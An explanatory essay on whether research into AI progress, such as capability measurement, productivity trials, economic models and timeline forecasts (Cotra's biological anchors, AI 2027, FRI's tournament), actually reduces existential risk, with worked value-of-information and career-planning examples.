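# Whether economic and forecasting research on AI progress helps reduce existential risk

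## The question, the kinds of research and what information is worth

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers who count artificial intelligence (AI) among its sources are mostly concerned with future systems. A system that could read scientific papers, plan, run experiments and predict how people behave might develop powerful technologies on its own, and people might be unable to stop it if its aims conflicted with theirs. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that the systems of that year were not a major source of existential risk because they lacked one or more of these skills, but that further progress might supply them. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers harm on the scale of very many deaths, or the loss of human control over AI, whether or not humanity could later recover.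 Some writers define it with a numerical threshold. A common one, used in the Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024), is the death of at least a tenth of the world's population, or a comparable social impact.

Much of the research that people fund in the hope of reducing existential risk studies AI's progress and effects rather than the design of AI systems. Researchers measure how fast AI is improving, test how much it helps people at work, model its effect on the economy and estimate when it will change the world. People, including some who do this work for a living, disagree about whether any of it makes a catastrophe less likely.

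### Four kinds of research

Capability measurement tracks what developers put into AI systems and what the systems can then do. The usual measure of input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The best-known measure of output is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that assesses catastrophic risks from AI systems acting on their own, publishes a chart of time horizons that has become perhaps the most famous result in AI safety.

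Productivity studies measure uplift, the change in a person's speed or output when they have AI help. The cleanest design is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who may use AI or on which tasks. Uplift bears on existential risk because if AI makes the people who build AI much faster, AI progress may speed itself up. In *Economists, mobilize*, joelbkr, a former economist who now does research at METR, argues that studies of how earlier AI systems affect ordinary jobs are "very much not first-order", while trials of AI on real technical work are among the things the field most needs. On this view, labour-market questions matter mainly where they bear on the productive capacity that AI companies may soon control.

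Economic models are used to estimate what follows if AI can do a given share of human work. The Global Priorities Institute lists as open the long-running question of whether AI could bring explosive growth or whether tasks that resist automation would hold back the whole economy. Related models cover the speed and course of take-off, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level at research to far beyond it. Others treat safety as a spending decision, as in Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* raises the possibility of a less direct route from economics to existential risk, in which mass unemployment destabilises politics and leads to a lasting totalitarian regime.

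Forecasts put probabilities on future events. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level. The level is often transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution, though forecasters use many other definitions. Some forecasts extrapolate trends. Others collect the judgement of specialists, or of superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. In practice, the four kinds of research use one another's results. A commenter on *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay critical of capability measurement, points out that the team behind the scenario AI 2027 extrapolated the curve of METR's time horizons to estimate when AI could automate coding.

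### From a result to a lower risk

A study can reduce risk only through the decisions people make. Its result has to change what someone with a decision to make believes, the new belief has to change the decision, and the new decision has to leave the world safer than the old one would have. If any of these steps fails, the study may still be good science, but it has not reduced risk in this way.

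*Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* sets out three conditions for a forecast to affect a decision: the question must bear on an important decision, the forecast must be accurate and trustworthy enough, and the person deciding must be willing to use it. Its author knew of few cases in which crowd forecasts had met all three. In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a former senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury, who now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, describes the same failures from inside government. Senior officials often do not know which risks they should be looking at, so they have not asked the questions that precise probabilities would answer. If a paper for a minister includes a raw percentage, the private office is likely to send it back as too technical. The former adviser sells training in forecasting methods and complains of losing funds to research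 and platforms, and so has an interest in making this case, but the obstacles described are concrete.

The last link is the hardest to check. Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies that tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. Forecasters have advised on some of them. *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, by the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), defends the field. One reader replied that the companies' policies are poor or ignored, and that FRI's advice may even have made them worse, since superforecasters tend to rate the existential danger low. The chief executive answered that the advice concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists have so far roughly agreed. This answers part of the objection but does not show that the advice improved the frameworks.

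Supporters of this research think it is worth funding because it can inform major decisions. Governments and philanthropists are spending billions of dollars on AI policy, and people choose careers according to when they expect powerful AI, so supporters think a small fraction of that money would be well spent on understanding AI progress better. FRI's chief executive says that the institute has informed AI companies' safety frameworks and advised senior US national security officials, though most of the details are confidential. One case he can discuss more openly is the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest. Its participants predicted that most existing AI benchmarks would soon be too easy to distinguish between models, and the tournament found that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving,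 the large philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, then invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament in its public write-up. joelbkr makes the case for economists in particular, arguing that very few people are working on the most important questions: how soon AI will sharply speed up AI research, how quickly something like superintelligence would follow, and what policy should do in response.

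Critics reply that the field has had enough time and money to show results. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by a forecaster who spent about a year at the top of the prediction site Manifold, estimates that the effective altruism movement has spent close to $100 million on forecasting, and finds no clear case in which a forecast demonstrably improved decisions about something people ultimately care about. The same movement can point to hens freed from cages and about 200,000 lives saved from malaria. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but nobody has a comparable set of past cases for extinction by AI. Other critics make the more serious charge that measuring AI progress speeds it up.

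Neither side has much public evidence. If the most useful advice is confidential, the scarcity of public evidence is only a weak reason to doubt its value, but outsiders also cannot confirm that value. Funders' behaviour is also inconclusive. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting carried a notice in February 2026 that the foundation was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than it had announced. The fund became inactive on March 30, but Coefficient Giving still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for transformative AI, where forecasting presumably has to compete with other ways of making AI safer.

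### What information is worth

In decision theory, the measure for the middle of the chain is the value of information, which is the expected value of the best choice after the study minus the expected value of the best choice now. Nobody knows the study's result beforehand, so the first expected value is an average over the possible results, each weighted by its probability.

The idea of calculating what information is worth dates from the middle of the last century. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites work by Robert Schlaifer from 1959, and by Howard Raiffa and Schlaifer from 1961. Health economists have since put the idea into practice, and *Value of information analysis for research decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020) introduced it for a task force of ISPOR, the health economists' professional society. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising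 research* distinguishes two quantities. The expected value of perfect information is the gain from removing all uncertainty, so no study can be worth more than that. The expected value of sample information is the gain from one specific set of data, which is what a research funder can pay for.

Suppose a funder can back only one of two programmes. Programme A might pay for safeguards that are ready within two years, and programme B for slower, more fundamental work. The funder thinks there is a 60% chance that powerful AI arrives early. The entries below are in units of risk reduction.

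| Programme | If AI arrives early (60%) | If AI arrives late (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 3.8 |

Without further research, the funder should choose A, which has the higher expected value, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 units. A funder who knew the arrival date would choose A if it were early and B if it were late, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 9.2 − 6.8 = 2.4 units. B becomes the better choice only when the chance of early arrival falls below 40%, where both programmes are worth 5.2. A study that lowers the funder's estimate from 60% to 45% would not change the choice, even though that is a large change in belief.

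A real study is sometimes wrong. Suppose one reports either "early" or "late" and is right 75% of the time, whether arrival is early or late. In 100 worlds, 60 with early arrival and 40 with late, it would report "late" in 15 of the early worlds and 30 of the late ones. After a report of "late", the chance of early arrival is therefore 15 in 45, or one third. That is below the 40% threshold, so the funder switches to B. Switching gains 6 units in each of the 30 late worlds and loses 9 in each of the 15 early ones, a net gain of 45 units over 100 worlds. The study is therefore worth 0.45 units, less than a fifth of the value of perfect knowledge.

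A study that is right 65% of the time is worth nothing, because neither result changes the funder's choice. It reports "late" in 21 early worlds and 26 late ones, so after a "late" result the chance of early arrival is about 45%, and the funder still prefers A. An "early" result strengthens the case for A. The study becomes worth something above an accuracy of about 69%, and each further percentage point adds roughly 0.08 units.

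The answer also depends on who is reading. A funder who began at 45%, close to the switching point, would gain about 0.73 units from the same 65% study. To a funder who began at 90%, even the study with 75% accuracy would be worthless. People who work on AI risk start from very different timelines, so one paper can be useless to one of them and valuable to another. (All of this supposes that the date of arrival affects which programme is best, which some researchers dispute.)

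Forecasters sometimes use "value of information" in a narrower sense. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and 3 superforecasters, drew up 75 forecasting questions and elicited the "value of information" of each for predicting whether AI will cause human extinction. This measures how much learning the answer would change a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk. A question could score well even if its answer would not change what any funder or government does.

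### What the calculation leaves out

The calculations above assume that one funder reads the study, gives it the right weight and acts on the result. If the chance of all that is only one in three, the 0.45 units fall to 0.15. The calculations also treat the study as free and instant. Research takes money and skilled people away from other work, and *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin* distinguishes predicting what will happen from producing new ideas that might change it. Waiting for the results also does harm, most of all if AI arrives early.

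Some omissions count in favour of research. Even if a funder learns nothing new from a study, the study may persuade someone else, such as a government that has not yet taken the problem seriously. In a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an organiser of annual AI forecasting surveys said that the surveys are meant to establish common knowledge of how fast AI is moving relative to what people expected, and to find out whose predictions hold up, rather than to yield predictions of direct use in decisions. The former Treasury adviser likewise thinks forecasts help most when two people in the same room discover that their estimates are 40 points apart.

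Research also builds expertise, which a calculation about a single study cannot include. Someone who has run one trial of AI in software work can run the next one faster and better, and a panel's scored forecasts from several years give a government some idea of whom to consult when it needs advice quickly. FRI's chief executive relies on this argument when he says that the next few years will show whose forecasts deserve trust. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a research organisation, which could use it to justify almost any study that changed nothing.

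The last thing this calculation leaves out is harm from publication. If a funder keeps the result private, the value of information can't be negative, because the funder can ignore it. A published result can have negative value, because investors and AI developers read the same charts as safety researchers. *Measuring is not enough anymore* argues that METR's time horizons have probably brought more venture capital into AI. If publishing the 75% study attracted enough investment to undo half a unit of risk reduction, the study would do slightly more harm than good, even though it led the funder to a better choice.

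## Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive

The funder in the earlier example chose between two programmes based on the probability that powerful AI would arrive early. Forecasters have tried to estimate that probability for real funders, governments and people choosing careers. Two of the best-known attempts are Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 and AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. Cotra's report, written for a philanthropic foundation with money to allocate, gave a median date of about 2050. AI 2027, written for the public and officials, describes AI doing nearly all of a leading company's research by mid-2027.

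### Biological anchors

Cotra was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and released her forecast as *Draft report on AI timelines*. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she discussed how its estimates should affect what people do. In *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander puts Open Philanthropy's wealth at $20 billion and guesses that it held most of the money in AI safety. If so, a mistake about when transformative AI would arrive could have misdirected much of the field.

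The report compares two quantities, year by year. One is the training compute that a transformative model would need, and the other is the most compute that any developer could afford. Transformative AI becomes possible when the second overtakes the first:

(compute needed with 2020 methods) ÷ (improvement in algorithms since 2020) ≤ (operations per dollar) × (dollars spent on one training run)

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra based her estimates of the compute needed on six biological anchors. One starts from the computation that a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Another uses all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. Three more assume a neural network of roughly the brain's size and differ in how long the network must work before it gets feedback on its performance. The last ties the size of the network to the amount of information in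 the human genome.

The table gives the report's central figures for each anchor, as quoted by a commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). The last two columns are a simplified illustration, based on the assumptions that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and that this number doubles every two and a half years. The largest training run is assumed to cost $1 billion in 2025 (the report's prediction), with the cost doubling every two years.

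| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Need halves every | Lowest it can fall | Year affordable | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 10²⁶ | 2028 | $3 billion |
| Brain-sized network, quick feedback | 10³¹ | 3 years | 3 × 10²⁹ | 2036 | $40 billion |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 × 10³⁰ | 2042 | $400 billion |
| Brain-sized network, slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 × 10³¹ | 2043 | $500 billion |
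| Brain-sized network, very slow feedback | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10³⁴ | 2052 | $13 trillion |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 10³⁶ | 2060 | $170 trillion |

The last two costs are implausibly high, so in practice those dates would be even later. Cotra gave each anchor a spread of values. She put 90% of her weight on the anchors combined and 10% on the possibility that all of them were far too low.

The compute estimates differ by a factor of ten trillion, but the dates in the illustration differ by only about thirty years because affordable compute grows tenfold in a little under four years. If the requirement is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date moves by about eleven years. The method can therefore give a median date despite huge uncertainty about the brain, but that median depends heavily on the weight given to each anchor.

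In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. A safety researcher replying to Yudkowsky thought the original dates had been too late mainly because the report left out how AI would speed up AI research before becoming transformative. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added this effect in a model. It existed as a spreadsheet by December 2021, and the foundation published it in early 2023.

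Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI is likely to kill everyone, objected more basically that the anchors had no bearing on how people would actually build AI. He thought Cotra should have said that she didn't know. The same safety researcher called biological anchors a bad way of predicting timelines, but better than all the others. He conceded that the argument depends on machines lagging behind nature by about the same margin in different fields, and that the support for this was an eight-page document.

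The parameters also leave a lot of room for judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of AI 2027, replaced each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet with a value he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the method could give either 2030 or 2050, people did not admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions. According to Scene Wiki's *Ajeya Cotra*, Scott Alexander has joked that Cotra should find a new consideration that moves her date to the mid-2030s, to match the current mood.

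### What the report did to grants

In 2025, Yudkowsky charged that long timelines had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. He believed the foundation had assumed a median timeline of more than thirty years and a chance of ruin below 10%, and that applicants had to argue from those premises to get money. He asked insiders to prove him wrong.

Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, replied that a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 had felt like ample reason to act urgently. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can.) During those years he spent a lot of time asking what the foundation should do if AGI were ten, five or three years away. Another commenter quoted a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky said that his belief in at least a 10% chance by 2036 was an important reason for giving AI such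 high priority. This commenter thought most of the safety funding was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, because many staff thought those scenarios were easier to influence.

The dates support Karnofsky on the main point. The foundation had decided to make AI a priority four years before Cotra's report, based on a probability that the report did not overturn. Medians of 2040 and 2050 both left a substantial chance of early arrival. Before the study began, the foundation's estimate was already well above the level at which it would have changed its decision, so Cotra would have had to find almost no chance of early AI to reverse it.

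That does not rule out smaller effects. Yudkowsky suspected that researchers knew what the foundation believed and shaped their work to match. The safety researcher remembered the opposite in at least one case. While he was at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, a member of the foundation's staff declined to tell him what they believed, so that grantees would not fit their views to the funder's. These recollections come from people with a stake in the argument, none of whom identifies a grant that the report changed. Open Philanthropy put the report first under "AI timelines" in a list of its staff's key writings, which shows that it valued the report but does not show how it used it.

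Karnofsky also objected to judging a funder by its forecasts at all. A funder can get the date wrong and still fund the right things, or the reverse. He recalled that some people with the shortest timelines wanted the foundation to spend more aggressively on alignment research and put less into policy, which he still thinks would have been worse.

### AI 2027

In 2021 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a story about how AI might develop up to 2026, and it held up fairly well. He and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 partly to finish that story. AI 2027 begins in summer 2025 and follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. By June 2027 most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully, and the story leads to human extinction unless people choose differently.

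The story is based on quantitative forecasts. These extrapolate METR's time horizons and, much as Cotra did, project how much compute the leading company would have. They also estimate how much faster research would go once AI was doing it.

The most technical criticism concerned one version of the model, which assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 10% less, even infinitely many doublings take only 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within five years, whether it starts at a minute or a day. Much of the forecast depends on this assumption, which a few years of data cannot confirm or rule out. Later doublings may really be easier, though, since an AI that can complete a one-year project probably lacks few of the skills needed for a two-year one. The group has since moved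 to a new calculation, the AI Futures Model, which lets readers set their own parameters.

The scenario reached people whom few timeline reports reach. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it and was worried about the subject. His comments are evidence that it got much more attention than most research, but they do not show that the US government did anything differently.

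The authors have kept comparing the scenario with events. One of them wrote in 2026 that events so far had looked fairly similar to it, while allowing that this could soon change. He also gave about a one in three chance to one of its more extravagant claims, that a robot economy would cover at least a fifth of the oceans by the end of 2032. (In the scenario, robots fill large parts of the oceans by early 2030.)

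Kokotajlo has moved his own dates both earlier and later. His median for AI that could replace people in 99% of remote jobs was once 2027, but it was later by the time the team was writing, and 2027 became an early, illustrative case. He later pushed his dates back again because he expected autonomous coding and the self-acceleration of AI to take longer. Briefly covered this in *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In a post that Longterm Wiki summarises, the team complained that major newspapers had compared the team's old mode (the single most likely year) with its new median (the year by which it thought arrival 50% likely). This made the change look larger than it was, because the median falls well after the mode in a distribution with a long tail.

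The title made this kind of confusion likely. Yudkowsky thought it sacrificed credibility once 2027 came for a short-term gain. Kokotajlo answered that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early on and would probably have changed the name if he had objected before publication. In hindsight, Kokotajlo prefers *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, his third choice in the team's vote. Another commenter doubted that the title mattered much, arguing that nobody will hold the year against the team if AI is plainly out of the ordinary by the end of 2027, and that calling the scenario *AI 2029* would not have spared the team criticism if it isn't.

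The former top forecaster on Manifold who wants to end funding for forecasting expects safety advocates to lose credibility when their early warnings don't come true. One AI 2027 author shares this worry but is unsure how much credibility they would lose. If the humans at OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, became redundant in 2030 instead of 2027, he thinks many people would still give the authors some credit. It is hard to tell who is right before the forecast date has passed. Officials who ignored a caveat about the difference between modal and median forecasts in 2025 may not look it up in 2028. But if AI's effects are visible everywhere by then, they are also unlikely to judge AI by one scenario.

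### How far apart the forecasts are

Definitions differ, so the table gives the event being forecast as well as the date. The Metaculus figure comes from the forecasting site's list of AGI questions as of July 2026. The dates for Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, come from *Timelines to what?*, an essay on Coefficient Giving's Substack. The others come from *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay by Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk.

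| Forecaster | Event | Central date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (early 2025) | AI comparable to a country full of geniuses | 2026 or 2027 | "almost certainly" by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | March 2031 | 25% by September 2028 |
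| Metaculus (July 2026) | First general AI system | October 2032 | |
| Toby Ord | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific progress | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | |

The forecasts' central dates differ by almost two decades, partly because they use different definitions. All of them are early by the standards of a few years ago. Helen Toner has pointed out that before ChatGPT, ten to twenty years counted as a short timeline, and people with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within thirty years. The average forecast on Metaculus fell from about fifty years away to about five over five years.

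Experts also disagree with one another less than their medians suggest. Ord compares forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil made in 2023 for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. The three medians were far apart, but the distributions overlapped heavily, and Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. Kokotajlo's current distribution is wider than the gap between his forecast and Erdil's. It peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AI will reach the stated level by then. 28% of the probability falls in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later.

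Ord suggests that a policymaker who heard Kokotajlo's forecast explained properly would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when transformative AI will arrive. Ord thinks this is a much better summary than "four years", which almost anyone would take to mean three to five. When a distribution is this wide, a forecaster can also learn something important that hardly changes what anyone should expect, because moving the median by two years usually changes the chance of arrival by any given date by only a few percentage points.

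### Whether dates change plans

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022) that the field had already gained most of the benefit of this research. He thought early surveys and reports had made it respectable to take AGI this century seriously, and that slightly more of the same evidence would not persuade people who still dismissed the idea. He also thought nearly everything worth doing was worth doing on any timeline, except at extremes such as one year versus a hundred. His examples were better risk assessment, serious regulation, competent people in government, and basic safety research.

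Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at writing text and generating images, because they knew what companies were working on. This confidence did not help them prepare very much. People still had to examine each system when it appeared, coordinate with other organisations and explain the risks to those who had ignored the forecasts.

One reader replied that budgets, at least, depend on when AGI is expected. Some projects are expensive enough to use up all the money available, and if AGI within ten years is twice as likely, it is worth paying twice as much for a project that helps only in that case. A technology that needs thirty years to take effect is worth less than half as much to someone who expects AGI in twenty years. Brundage accepted that decisions about funding an AI developer or buying compute might be sensitive to timelines,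 and said that if he rewrote the post he would probably mention this as a prominent counterexample.

Brundage changed his mind in 2024 and explained why in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He had come to think that most policymakers will not act unless they see a situation as urgent, so somebody has to give them credible evidence that it is. His example was Covid, which followed many pandemic warnings that governments did not act on. He hoped that measurements of AI capabilities, and extrapolations from them, would provide that evidence.

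Brundage still held that many of the right policies depend little on exactly when transformative AI arrives. He gave up only the claim that people had already been persuaded. He now values timeline research mostly for its effect on people who do not yet believe that AI is close, and even an imprecise forecast can have that effect. He also admitted that policy might move slowly even if forecasting became very rigorous.

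Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, made a harsher version of the original argument in 2025. She wants to pause the development of frontier models indefinitely, until it is safe to continue. She thinks that the risk has been too high and too close for at least two years, and that a pause would be needed on any plausible timeline. She argued that if every new forecast changes what someone should do, their plan is too fragile to be worth pursuing. She had seen people abandon promising projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster but predictably worse ones.

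A critic of Elmore's post agreed that people plan too much around a median year but listed decisions that do depend on dates. If the present US administration will make the crucial choices, campaigners, including PauseAI, need a different political strategy. If the choices come many years from now, the people making them may not remember anything said in 2025, so building institutions could be worth more than publicity. Philanthropists have to decide when to spend, and technical researchers need to guess whether transformative systems will resemble current ones. Elmore replied that forecasts cause panic and lead people to quibble over dates instead of facing the evidence.

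Her argument works best for someone who has already found a strong intervention and is suited to it. It helps a funder with twenty applications or a student who has not chosen a career much less, because they are still comparing interventions, and timelines matter to that comparison. Even for advocates of a pause, the timeline affects whether to lobby the officials now in power or spend ten years building a movement.

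### A master's degree or a job

*Timelines to what?* works through a decision of this kind. Someone can take an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each year of work through 2036 and make no difference after that. Their effectiveness is otherwise constant.

The simplest way to use a forecast in choosing between the job and the degree is to treat the median date for transformative AI, here the end of 2033, as a deadline. Taking the job now leaves seven years of work before then. Getting the degree first leaves five, each worth 1.4 years without the degree, so the two options tie at seven.

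A distribution weights each year's work by the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance averages 95% in 2027–28, 75% in 2029–32 and 48% in 2033–36, which fits the same median. The degree then wins very slightly, as it does in the essay. Treating the median as a deadline gave no credit for work in 2034–36, when the degree still helps, even though AI might well arrive after that.

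The essay then questions whether planners should use an arrival date at all. People will make some of the most important decisions about AI before a given milestone and others after it, so planners should ask when people will make those decisions. In a conversation with the essay's author, Greenblatt endorsed a rough split of 15% of these decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later. These dates are noticeably later than his dates for AI capabilities. Weighting by these shares increases the degree's advantage.

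The last step accounts for leverage, which is how much one person's work can change the outcome in each period. If the critical decisions come soon, fewer people are working on the problem, and they can see which companies and governments matter. The essay therefore multiplies the weight on the years before 2029 by three and divides the weight on the years after 2036 by three. Rescaled to total 100%, the weights for the four periods are about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

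| Method | Weight on 2027–28 | Weight on 2029–32 | Weight on 2033–36 | Job now | Degree first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median as deadline | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Distribution (illustrative) | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Importance of decisions | 15 | 25 | 20 | 60 | 63 |
| Importance and leverage | 45 | 25 | 20 | 90 | 63 |

In each row, the job's score is the sum of the three weights, and the degree's score is 1.4 times the sum of the last two. The table leaves out the years after 2036 because the degree doesn't affect them. When we count leverage, the job scores much higher than the degree.

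This result depends much more on the multiplier than on the forecast. With Greenblatt's shares, the job is better whenever work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. If the multiplier is three, the degree is the better choice only if the share of important decisions before 2029 is below 6%, rather than 15%. The essay takes its multiplier from an internal 2024 Coefficient Giving survey that asked a slightly different question, and the author concedes that the numbers may be totally wrong. A student in this position would probably learn more from better evidence about leverage than from a more exact date for transformative AI.

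### Leverage and slow projects

Forethought, a research group that studies how society might handle the transition to advanced AI, examines that assumption in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The note compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and gives examples of work that suits some of them better than others.

| More valuable if automation comes soon | More valuable if it comes late |
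|---|---|
| Investing in the AI companies that lead now | Outreach to school and university students |
| Detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready to use | Backing candidates for state or junior national office, who may rise later |
| | Building an AI safety field in China |

Worlds where transformative AI arrives early have the advantages already mentioned, and the risk of AI takeover is probably higher in them, which leaves more risk to remove. Worlds where it arrives later give people more time to gather money, staff and understanding. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources two to six times.

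In the note, Forethought also estimates that avoiding a takeover is worth 30–50% more if automation arrives around 2035 than if it arrives by 2027, mainly because a sudden early transition is more likely to leave power in very few hands. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve this larger reduction, and should concentrate on short timelines. It thinks funders should lean towards the later part of a two-to-ten-year range, since they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2028. For work on improving the future once humanity has avoided a takeover, Forethought favours timelines of more than ten years.

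These estimates are rough, as Forethought acknowledges, but they weaken the case for a single multiplier for everyone. A student, a senior official and a foundation can accept the same forecast and still have good reasons to plan for different dates.

Ord thinks that nobody should be confident in a narrow range of dates, because experts who know the evidence have disagreed for years. He concludes that people working on AI risk should spread their efforts over the full range of forecast dates. Governments and universities do too little to prepare for AI that arrives soon. People already working on the problem may instead be betting on an early date when they only need to hedge against one.

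Ord argues in part that a later transition would take place in a different world. By 2035 the US will have had two more presidential elections, other companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment could have changed what voters will accept. Plans built around today's companies and politicians would be less valuable in that world, while slow projects would be more valuable, such as founding a research field or an organisation, finishing a PhD, or rising through a government department. For example, more than 10,000 people have joined Giving What We Can, whose members promise part of their income to charity, since Ord co-founded it in 2009.

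He gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. For the same reason, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, even after accounting for timelines and for the problem being more neglected now.

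A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* argued that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less likely to help if AI comes early. If so, a community unsure of the date should favour work aimed at short timelines. Forethought partly agrees, since a research team assembled for an early transition can move on to other problems, but it adds that some slow work has to begin now to be useful later.

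How much the disagreement over dates matters depends on how valuable the slow project would be compared with the best quick alternative. With Ord's one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, a five-year project is worth starting if, finished in time, it would be worth more than 1.25 times the alternative. Greenblatt's dates give roughly a 50% chance that AI research is fully automated within about five years. If that would make the project worthless, it has to be worth more than twice the alternative when finished in time. Ord and Greenblatt would therefore disagree about a project worth 1.5 times the alternative, but both would start one worth three times the alternative.

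## Panels of experts and superforecasters

Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and Ord each make their own forecasts, so a funder choosing between them can't score them on a common set of questions. A panel asks many people the same closely defined questions, so anyone can compare their answers and eventually score them. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs such panels on AI. One of its founders is Philip Tetlock, whose long-running studies of geopolitical forecasting gave superforecasters their name.

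### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI's best-known exercise ran from June to October 2022. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find. The new tournament was meant to do better. It had 169 participants, divided about equally between superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other fields. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so she has probably swapped the two figures.)

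Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described the four stages in episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, FRI merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout, producing more than five million words.

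Accuracy is hard to reward when the question is whether humanity will survive until 2100. For dates after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict what other participants will say and earn more for accurate predictions. This should encourage careful thought if careful thinkers tend to reach similar answers. FRI also paid cash prizes to people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

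The table gives each group's median, from Hadshar's write-up. "Extinction" includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, and "catastrophe" means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
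| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

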